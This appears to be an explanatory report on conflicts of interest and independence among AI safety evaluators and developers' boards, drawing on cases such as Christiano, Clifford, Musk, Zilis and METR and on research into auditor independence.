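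Courts do not require perfect recusal. Elon Musk had a stake on both sides of Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity and did not fully recuse himself. According to the law firm Morris James, Delaware's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that this did not by itself prove unfair dealing, because other evidence showed that he had not dominated the board's deliberations. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) describes a similar result at Oracle, where a prominent director and shareholder was on both sides of a purchase. The court held that his potential to influence the board did not make him its controller, and it praised the independent committee that had handled the deal.

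A court reviewing a merger can consider whether the price was fair as well as how the deal was made. A safety rating has no price to check, so readers depend more on the process that produced it. An incomplete recusal that a court would forgive in a merger could therefore do more damage at an evaluator.

### Christiano and the government's model evaluations

Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board, it said he would recuse himself at CAISI "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". He had worked on evaluating frontier models at CAISI, including their national security implications, so he gave up a substantial part of his job there.

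A recusal that covered only OpenAI's models would have left most of the conflict in place. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models CAISI evaluates, so a harsh finding about a competitor can help OpenAI as much as a lenient one about its own model. Evaluators also tend to reuse their tests, so if Christiano helped decide how to measure hacking ability in one of Google's models, he would influence how CAISI later measured it in OpenAI's.

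Evaluating competitors' models would also give him their secrets. Suppose he learned at CAISI that a competitor was two weeks from releasing a powerful model. He would still know this when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, on which he sits, discussed whether to delay an OpenAI model. Competitors might respond by showing CAISI less, so the wider recusal protects the government's access as well as its impartiality.

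A federal criminal statute generally bars government employees from taking part in particular matters that would directly affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director.

CAISI also writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Christiano could presumably still contribute to those and to general research on AI risk, but some of this work could raise the same conflict in a weaker form. For example, a draft standard on how long to test a model before release might not name any company, but a short testing period would suit a developer that releases models often. Whether such a draft counts as "OpenAI-related" depends on who decides, and the announcement leaves this open.

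It also describes the recusal in only one direction. On OpenAI's committee, Christiano might have to judge whether the company had responded adequately to a finding by CAISI, where he still works. He could defer too much to his government colleagues, or be reluctant to let the company seem to have ignored them. This conflict looks milder than the first, since both bodies want the model to be safe, but the committee should probably have a rule for it.

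Overall, the arrangement seems sound because CAISI has other people who can evaluate models, and Christiano advises the agency rather than running it. But it also means the government can no longer use him for some of the work he knows best.

### Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. He had also been the prime minister's AI adviser and written the government's AI action plan. On September 2, 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he meant to remain ARIA's chair. His new job appears to have included working with the British government, which oversees ARIA.

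Officials had known of Clifford's plans since July 31, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). They assessed the conflict and agreed on safeguards in August with the interim head of the department's civil service. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be seen as benefiting Anthropic, and further measures would keep information he obtained at ARIA from being used to benefit the company. Anthropic described the arrangement more narrowly, as recusal from any matters involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

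Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests taxpayers' money in research that often concerns AI. In the committee's letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. She also asked whether any conflict would be "too significant to be managed through recusal". McDonald replied two weeks later, describing the safeguards in detail but not identifying such a conflict.

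Clifford announced his departure on September 7. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Guardian's account, in which pressure from senior MPs forced him out. Clifford presented the decision as his own, writing that he had just completed his first full term and did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction from ARIA’s incredible work".

Both accounts could be true, since people often make their own decisions under pressure. McDonald dates the decision to September 6, two days after Onwurah's letter. The accounts still imply different things about recusal. If the publicity was the problem, the safeguards might have worked, but in the Guardian's version, senior MPs did not accept them as sufficient. Five days was too short to find out who was right. Stan reports no allegation that Clifford had acted improperly.

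The business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. McDonald's letter lists a second and much wider set of safeguards for those two months:

- Clifford had to stay out of discussions as well as decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
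- ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to recuse himself from papers about possible ones.
- He could not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards.

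Clifford's caretaker period therefore came with stricter rules than officials had accepted when he planned to stay on. Officials may have been responding to the criticism, or may have realized that the August rules did not cover the papers and conversations that come before a decision. Even the second set relied on Clifford to notice some of the conflicts. It also required him to avoid appearing to favour Anthropic, which he could not do by leaving a room.

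Clifford's position as chair of ARIA made recusal harder than it was for Christiano. A chair helps set an agency's priorities, and doing that at ARIA without influencing the AI sector is hard. If Clifford had followed the wider rules for years, others would have had to lead the agency on one of its main subjects.

Britain had tried a similar approach with Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. He and the head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed a joint statement on how to handle his conflicts of interest. Parliament received a summary, but the department head declined to publish the statement itself because it was commercially sensitive. The Clifford safeguards are at least specific enough for an outsider to compare with what Clifford did.

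### An invented evaluator with two conflicted directors

An imaginary evaluator has a seven-member board that makes 40 decisions a year. In 24 of these, the board rates developer A or compares it with its rivals. Two of the directors advise A, so they recuse themselves from all 24, or 60 percent of the board's decisions. Later, a third director also starts to advise A.

The board can still act only if it has a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must be present. Rules differ on whether a recused director counts. Delaware has long let boards count conflicted directors who are present, while Britain's standard company articles exclude directors from the quorum for deals in which they have an interest. By default in Delaware, a board of seven needs four directors for a quorum, and a decision needs yes votes from a majority of those present.

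| | Two directors recused | Three directors recused |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who can vote | 5 | 4 |
| If recused directors don't count as present: yes votes needed at full attendance | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| If they don't count: absences the board can survive | 1 | 0 |
| If recused directors count as present: yes votes needed at full attendance | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| If they count: absences the board can survive | 2 | 0 |

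Counting the recused directors as present helps less than it seems to, because they cannot vote and so each has the same effect as a vote against. With three recused, all four of the others would have to attend and agree for a motion to pass. A single dissenter could stop the board from rating A either harshly or favourably.

Suppose instead that recused directors leave and don't count toward the quorum, and that each of the others misses one meeting in ten. With two directors recused, the board would lack a quorum for about two of the 24 decisions on average. With three recused, it would lack one for about eight. The evaluator could change its bylaws to lower the quorum to three, the minimum Delaware allows for a board this size, but then two of the seven directors could decide a rating.

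Recusal removes a larger share of the board's expertise than of its votes, because developers usually want advisers who understand the technology. Suppose that three of the seven directors can follow a technical evaluation and that two of those three advise A. Only one specialist then remains for the 24 decisions. If she becomes the third director to join A, none of the remaining four can tell whether the staff's tests were sound. The evaluator could hire an outside expert to advise them, but it would have to find one without ties to A or its competitors.

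The other 16 decisions, which include the budget, the choice of a head of testing and the scoring criteria, may matter even more. For example, A might publish excellent safety policies but do badly in tests of how its models behave. A board vote on whether policies should count for half of each company's score or a tenth would then affect every later rating of A, but all seven directors would vote because the proposal does not mention A. To avoid this, the advisers would also have to recuse themselves from decisions about methods and money, which would leave them very little to do as directors.

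### A test for using recusal

Recusal can protect independence when a conflict affects only a small part of a person's work, other people can make the decision without relying on choices that person has already influenced, and they know about the conflict before the work begins. For example, if a director's brother applied for one of an evaluator's fifty research grants, the director could disclose this and let colleagues handle the application.

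Clifford's tie to Anthropic was known, at least to officials, but it was not a narrow conflict for the chair of an agency that funds so much AI research. Christiano's conflict at CAISI was broad, but the work it affected was distinct enough for other staff to take over. The two advisers in the invented case could recuse themselves from A's ratings, but recusing themselves from the methods behind those ratings would mean giving up most of their role.

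Recusal fails when a conflict of interest affects an organization's strategy, methods or tone. Tone is the hardest to deal with because no single vote decides it. If a respected director habitually objects to the word "dangerous" in reports about any company, staff may start writing "concerning" in their first drafts, including drafts about the developer that the director advises. This could soften the report on that developer even if the director left every meeting about the company.

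Before approving a second role, an organization can apply the test by marking every item on the previous year's agendas that the new tie would have affected. If only a few items are marked, and none concerns the budget, the methods or the choice of senior staff, recusal will probably work. Otherwise the person should choose between the two roles.

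## Does resigning from a board but continuing to advise remove the conflict?

Resigning from a board takes away a person's vote, but much of the conflict remains if they keep advising the organization. An adviser can still hear its plans and influence its managers, and usually owes it less loyalty than a director does. Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI's board in 2018 is an unusually well-documented example because his later lawsuit made public many of the messages from the time.

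### Musk's exit in 2018

On February 20, 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board but "continue to donate and advise". Musk ran Tesla, which was becoming more focused on AI, and OpenAI said his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict".

The conflict had already begun. According to a timeline that OpenAI later published, Musk said in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". A director who wants his organization to join a company he runs has an interest on both sides of the deal.

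Leaving the board dealt with that part of the problem, because the four remaining directors could turn down a merger without Musk taking part. But he stayed close to OpenAI in other ways. According to the judge's order, he paid just under $10 million towards its office space after he resigned, with the last payment in September 2020. Sam Altman sent him draft terms for a new for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. By OpenAI's account, Musk was still advising it in December 2018, ten months after his resignation, when he told it to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

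OpenAI had ordinary reasons to keep a large donor informed. But the donor also ran a company that wanted to hire the same researchers as OpenAI, and he no longer owed OpenAI a director's duty of loyalty.

### Shivon Zilis, adviser and then director

Shivon Zilis began advising OpenAI unpaid, for about ten hours a week, and later also worked for three of Musk's companies, according to Local News Matters. In 2018, around the time Musk left the board, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. According to a CNN report included in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Musk replied that he wanted her to stay close and friendly, and that he planned to try to recruit several of OpenAI's staff to Tesla.

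CNN places this exchange after Musk's resignation. However, Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reports that OpenAI's lawyers also showed the jury messages in which Musk appeared to be recruiting OpenAI's staff while he was still a director. A director who recruits an organization's staff for his own company may well breach the duty of loyalty, but a former director can usually recruit them unless he uses confidential information or has signed a contract that forbids it. Resigning would therefore have reduced Musk's legal risk, but it would not have made the recruitment any less harmful to OpenAI.

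OpenAI wanted Musk to have some of the information that Zilis passed on. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* that she was a go-between for Musk and the other founders, who she testified were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". The text about keeping information flowing looks worse because she was asking Musk, not OpenAI, how to handle the role.

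Altman later invited Zilis onto the board, and she served from 2020 to 2023. In 2021 she had twins with Musk, and the two agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish the story. The board discussed whether she should stay and decided she could. Brockman testified that he had trusted her to manage any conflict.

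Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director. She also voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Musk heavily criticized. That vote is good evidence that she did not simply follow his wishes, but weak evidence about whether she told him anything, since a director can vote independently and still share information privately. The board had only her word on this, and until July 2022 it did not know it had a reason to ask.

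Zilis left OpenAI's board because Musk was starting a competitor. She texted a friend that "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and plans to recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". According to Hinchliffe, Zilis was sorry to leave because the seat had let her keep contributing while she raised her children.

After resigning, she stopped receiving board papers, but she still knew OpenAI's plans up to early 2023. According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI in March of that year, so her knowledge would have been most valuable to a competitor just after she left. No court has found that she misused it.

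### How each side read the record

OpenAI (2025) called the lawsuit the work of "a frustrated commercial competitor". At trial, its lawyers presented Zilis as Musk's source inside the organization. One of them, William Savitt, said outside court that her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did".

Musk's side presented him as a donor whom the other founders had misled. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had told him only the bare outline of its for-profit plans. The judge's order partly supports this, since she saw no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap on investors' profits or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. When Zilis was asked whether her loyalties had been divided, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

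Musk's fraud claim would be too late if he had discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI therefore benefited from evidence that he stayed well informed after he left the board, while Musk benefited from evidence that he did not. Texts and emails from 2018 and 2019 are better evidence of what he knew than either side's statements in 2026.

In May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*).

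Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk should have known was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. The verdict does not settle whether Musk's advisory role, or anything Zilis told him, breached a duty to OpenAI. The antitrust claims in the same lawsuit concern board seats held by other people.

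### What a resignation ends

When a director resigns and does nothing else, the parts of the conflict fall into three groups:

- **Gone at once:** the vote, the general duty to act in the organization's interest, and the right to see board papers.
- **Still there until the person gives them up:** shares, pay, and informal access to managers and staff.
- **Impossible to give up:** knowledge of the organization's plans, friendships and family ties.

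A donor may also keep some legal rights that do not depend on a board seat. OpenAI argued that Musk could not sue over his gifts because he had made them through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money and only take the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue to enforce the purpose of his donations, since he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so.

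Leaving a board to become an adviser can make a person's influence harder to see. Suppose Maya runs an evaluator and sits on a developer's board. The board is about to decide whether to shorten the safety tests for a new model, and Maya's evaluator hopes to sell the developer those tests. As a director, she must tell the other directors about this interest, and the minutes should record that she did.

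Suppose Maya resigns and becomes an adviser. The chief executive phones her before the board meeting, likes her suggestion and presents it to the board as his own. She has no vote, but her view may have more influence than before, because the directors hear it as management's proposal. They may not know that she was consulted, and she owes the developer only what her contract requires. The public may not know about her role either. American charities, for instance, name their directors in their annual tax filings but need not name unpaid advisers.

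Resigning from a board reduces a person's power because they lose their vote, which matters especially on a small board such as OpenAI's, where Musk had been one of five directors. Managers can also ignore an adviser or stop calling, but they cannot keep a director out of meetings just because they dislike the advice. OpenAI went ahead with its for-profit arm even though Musk had not replied to the draft terms. Resigning reduces a person's power more when the managers did not much want their advice. The remaining danger is greatest when the adviser and the chief executive are close.

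### What former directors still owe

Under section 170(2) of the UK's Companies Act 2006, two duties continue after a director leaves office. Former directors must still avoid conflicts of interest in exploiting property, information or opportunities that they learned of while in office. They also must not accept benefits from outsiders in return for things they did, or failed to do, as directors.

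The first of these rules grew out of cases such as *Industrial Development Consultants v. Cooley* (1972). Cooley, the company's managing director, had tried and failed to win it a contract with the Eastern Gas Board. The gas board then offered the work to him personally. He told his company that he was ill, got it to release him, and took the contract. The judge made him hand over his profit, although the company had only about a one-in-ten chance of winning the work itself. An evaluator's director would run the same risk if they learned that a developer planned a large testing programme, resigned, and bid for the work through a private firm.

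Delaware case law is similar. A director's duties generally end on resignation, but a former director may not exploit the organization's confidential information or take an opportunity they began to divert while in office. Resigning also does not excuse earlier breaches.

A former director's continuing duty protects the organization they left, which may not be the one whose independence is in doubt. If someone leaves a developer's board and joins an evaluator, the duty forbids them to exploit the developer's secrets, including any that reveal a dangerous flaw, but it does not stop them from asking the evaluator to be lenient with their former colleagues. The duty is more useful when someone moves from an evaluator to a developer, because it bars them from using the evaluator's unpublished test questions to help the developer pass.

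### Advisers who act as directors

British law can also treat someone as a director without a formal appointment. A person who does a director's job in practice is a de facto director. A shadow director is someone whose directions or instructions the board is "accustomed to act" on. Shadow directors owe the same general duties as other directors, so far as those duties can apply to them. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v. Deverell* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that advice can count as a direction, and that a shadow director need not control everything the company does.

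Few advisers to AI developers would meet that test. Suppose a board makes 20 major decisions a year and follows an adviser's view on the two that concern releasing a model. That probably wouldn't amount to a habit of obedience, even though those two decisions may matter most for safety. The Companies Act also exempts advice given in a professional capacity, which clearly covers lawyers and accountants and might cover a technical consultant.

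Delaware has no matching statute. Its courts impose a director's duties on outsiders mainly when they control the company, as Signal controlled UOP in the *Weinberger* case. If an organization keeps a former director as an adviser, the contract should therefore require the adviser, at a minimum, to disclose other roles, keep the organization's information confidential, and stay out of matters in which they have an interest.

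### The three-year look-back

Stock exchanges consider past ties to a company when deciding whether a director is independent. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if, within the last three years, they were an employee of the company or a close relative was one of its executive officers. The same applies if the director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve-month period within those years, apart from directors' fees and certain other payments. Nasdaq also uses a three-year period.

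The rule does not cover some advisers. A consultant paid $10,000 a month receives exactly $120,000 a year, which does not exceed the limit. An unpaid adviser also passes the numerical test, as does someone who has just left the board after years as an outside director. The New York Stock Exchange separately requires the board to find that each independent director has no "material relationship" with the company. This could exclude some of these people, but the board makes that judgment about its own members.

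The exchange first proposed five years and settled on three as a compromise in 2003. Neither period fits AI particularly well, because some sources of a conflict last much longer than others. The release date of an unfinished model may be worthless to a competitor after six months, while a friendship or a large shareholding can last for decades.

The start date of a waiting period matters at least as much as its length. If an organization borrowed the three-year rule and counted from the day Musk left OpenAI's board, it would have considered him free of the tie in February 2021. Counting from his last payment would move that date to September 2023. The later date is more sensible for someone who keeps donating and advising, since the relationship had plainly not ended in 2018.

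### Christiano's and Hendrycks's exits

Paul Christiano left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when he joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and did not stay on as an adviser. He had also been a board member and technical adviser at the evaluator METR, which lists him as "no longer affiliated" but gives no date or reason. Leaving was probably as much a requirement as a choice, because a government official who helps to evaluate models could hardly have kept such posts.

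Some ties remained even after that exit. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and he presumably knows many of the people there. He now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, so if METR examines OpenAI again, as it did after the Hugging Face breach, he could have to judge the work of an evaluator he once helped govern. He might trust its findings too readily. That would be a fairly benign bias at a developer, but his colleagues on the committee should know the history.

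He also joined OpenAI's parent only about two years and five months after leaving Anthropic's trust, so a three-year look-back would still have applied if it covered former trustees. Most of what he had learned about Anthropic's models was probably out of date by then, after several new generations. Anything he knew about the company's leaders and how they handle a crisis would have been much less out of date.

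In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up a financial stake rather than a board seat. The stake was in Gray Swan, a testing company he had co-founded with Zico Kolter. The Center's political arm had been sponsoring a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and critics objected that a company like Gray Swan could profit from such a law.

That answered the complaint directly, because Hendrycks could no longer gain from a rise in Gray Swan's value. He remained an adviser to xAI, reportedly for a salary of one dollar a year and no shares. Those terms gave him almost no financial interest in xAI, but they did not make him independent of it. The tie could matter when the Center discusses xAI or criticizes xAI's competitors. None of this suggests that he changed the Center's positions to suit a company.

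In late 2024 he also became an adviser, on similar terms, to Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. It is unclear which of these roles he still holds, particularly now that xAI has merged with SpaceX. Advisers' departures are rarely announced, even when their appointments were. Safety organizations could easily make this clear by listing start and end dates for their leaders' outside roles.

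### Which steps remove which part of the conflict

The table shows a director who leaves a developer's board and then takes further steps, one at a time. Each row includes the steps above it.

| Step | Vote | Financial stake | New information | Old information | Personal loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns but keeps advising | Removed | Remains | Remains, by invitation | Remains | Remains |
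| Sells any shares and gives up pay | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Stops advising and ends informal access | Removed | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Waits three years | Removed | Removed | Removed | Mostly out of date | Weaker, but may remain |

Resigning from OpenAI's board removed Musk's vote but little else. Selling shares removes a conflict only if those shares created it. In 2019, Musk asked OpenAI to state publicly that he had no financial interest in its for-profit arm, but his conflict came from his stake in Tesla, which he kept.

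Hendrycks took the second step at Gray Swan. Christiano reached the third at Anthropic and METR, and Matt Clifford took a simpler route at ARIA by giving up one of his two roles. How far someone needs to go depends on what they do next. A former director of a developer who wants to write about AI policy can probably stop at the first step, provided they disclose the tie whenever it is relevant. Someone who will rate the developer's models should complete at least the third step before starting, and preferably the fourth.

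The third step is the easiest to fake because outsiders cannot observe private phone calls. An organization can make it more credible by closing the former director's accounts, telling staff in writing that the former director no longer has access, and asking the former director to confirm each year that they have received nothing confidential.

Ties through marriage or shared children will not fade in three years, and nobody can be expected to give them up. If the relative runs or partly owns the developer, the only real remedy is for someone else to oversee it. Zilis reached that conclusion about her own board seat in 2023, when Musk's company became a competitor.

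## Which rules keep evaluators and auditors independent?

Auditors are more truthful when the company they examine doesn't choose or pay them and when someone else checks their work. The best evidence for this is an experiment on factory pollution in India. The evidence for other common safeguards, such as disclosure and cooling-off periods, is weaker or more mixed. AI evaluators have written their own rules, mostly about money, but developers still decide who may test their unreleased models.

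### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, less than an honest audit usually cost to carry out.

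Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Working with the regulator, they changed four things at a randomly chosen half:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor's fee came from a common pool. It was a flat rate, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
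3. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings without warning. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 percent.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by the agency's.

Towards the end, the same agency staff made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent.

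Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the reform did not work by bringing in more honest people. That is encouraging for AI safety, where qualified evaluators are hard to replace.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Most readers of an AI evaluation can't punish the developer, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

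Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. A common pool without the surprise checks might have achieved much less, since auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

An AI version might have developers pay into a fund that assigns evaluators and pays a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would be easier in one respect than in Gujarat, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary. A second team can check how often a model helped with a hacking task, for example. But many important findings in AI are judgments, such as that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low", and a second team can't check those by measurement as an agency can with smoke.

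Who pays also seems to matter in credit ratings, which involve judgment too. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Money and executives in medicine

Medicine has the longest record of research on how study results vary with who funds them. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were about 27 percent more likely to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

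By the usual criteria, the manufacturers' studies were about as sound as the others, and they did better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who got which treatment, so careless methods did not seem to explain the gap. Part of the gap may be innocent, since a company has reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished. Similarly, an AI evaluator could run every test correctly but choose tests that make a developer look good.

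*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., 2017) examined 104 large American patient groups. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotech companies, and at least 39 percent had a current or former industry executive on the board.

McCoy and colleagues counted ties but did not measure their effects. Lin and colleagues (2017) came closer by studying public comments on a federal guideline that discouraged heavy opioid prescribing. Groups that took money from opioid manufacturers were more likely to oppose the guideline than groups with no industry funding, but the manufacturers may have funded groups that already agreed with them.

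Refusing a company's money may not keep a safety organization independent if one of the company's executives stays on its board. In their research on charity lobbying, Ahn and colleagues still found an effect of shared directors after they excluded companies that donated. A safety organization could therefore bar developers' current executives from its board. It should lose little by doing so, because directors need less technical knowledge than the staff who run tests.

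### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common safeguard. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One group guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had studied the jar more closely suggested a figure to them.

When the advisers, like the guessers, earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and kept this secret, they suggested about $20. When they had to disclose the conflict, they suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

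The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. They may also have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The same three researchers reported more evidence of the effect in 2011.

Later work found that disclosure helps when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many who would have to disclose it chose to avoid it, so that they would have nothing to report. A public register might likewise persuade some of an evaluator's researchers to turn down paid advisory posts at developers. It is less likely to help with conflicts that people can't drop, such as those arising from a marriage.

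Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiments, AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, and they publish their methods expecting experts to criticize them. Evaluators should still disclose their conflicts, but disclosure works poorly as a substitute for other rules, and some organizations in AI safety have relied on it heavily. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy for the grantmaking Long Term Future Fund, proposed that relatively few conflicts should require a fund member to withdraw completely, and promised openness about the rest, partly to compensate. A romantic relationship with an applicant, current or ended within the past year, would still require recusal.

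### Cooling-off periods

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, includes a one-year cooling-off rule. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant, their former accounting firm generally cannot audit the company for a year. The rule restricts the firm rather than the person who moved because the firm's staff might go easy on a former colleague.

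Research on such moves is mixed. Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported more unusual accounting adjustments and more often only just met analysts' profit forecasts. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no sign that companies manipulated their profits more after hiring finance executives straight from their auditors. Both studies used data from before the Act, so they help show whether these moves are a problem, but not whether one year is long enough to fix it.

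Gujarat let auditors work at the same plant for no more than three years in a row, but they still needed the next plant to hire them. This suggests that time limits alone may not keep auditors independent.

A one-year rule like the American one would be more disruptive in AI than in accounting. If a researcher who had tested Anthropic's models at METR took a senior job at Anthropic, METR would have to stop reviewing the company for a year. Large companies can switch to another big accounting firm, but very few organizations can do what METR does.

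American rules are narrower for people who move the other way, from a company to its auditor. These people may not work on the audit of any period in which the company employed them. An AI evaluator could similarly keep former developer staff from testing models they helped build. Those staff could still test later models, although friendships and unsold shares would need separate rules.

### METR's rules and their gaps

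METR studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its main public commitments on independence are:

- **Company money:** It has not accepted funding from AI companies.
- **Employees' money:** It cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".
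- **Free use of models:** It does accept access and "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text by which developers charge for their models.
- **Remaining conflicts:** It tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses in its assessments any that it could not resolve.

The policy on employees' donations would exclude even $50 from a junior engineer, including a gift directed through a charitable fund, but it does not mention investors. METR thanks donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The policy may therefore allow money from Tallinn, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but not from an Anthropic engineer. METR also receives money from pooled funds, whose many donors could include a developer's employee. These gaps in the policy do not show that any donor has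 influenced METR's findings.

METR can probably afford to close some of them. Its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Other evaluators have less choice. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. Accounting can exaggerate such a fall, because charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Still, an organization in that position would find it hard to turn down a large donor.

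Free tokens are a kind of income too. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would raise METR's costs across much of its work. Publishing the yearly value of each company's free tokens would let readers judge how much losing them would matter.

METR also restricts what its staff know and say. According to METR's account of its security, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. These barriers are meant to protect developers' secrets, but they also make recusal easier, because a colleague with a conflict of interest would not normally see the results. Staff should also avoid sweeping comparisons of developers outside official communications. This prevents leaks, but the public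 may hear fewer frank opinions from people who know the models well.

### A review that Anthropic could have blocked

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how these rules work in practice. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests.

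Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. Five employees at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, which METR thought could have biased the result. Such flaws make sponsored research hard to judge, because even if every employee answered honestly, the survey would provide little evidence about whether the risk was very low.

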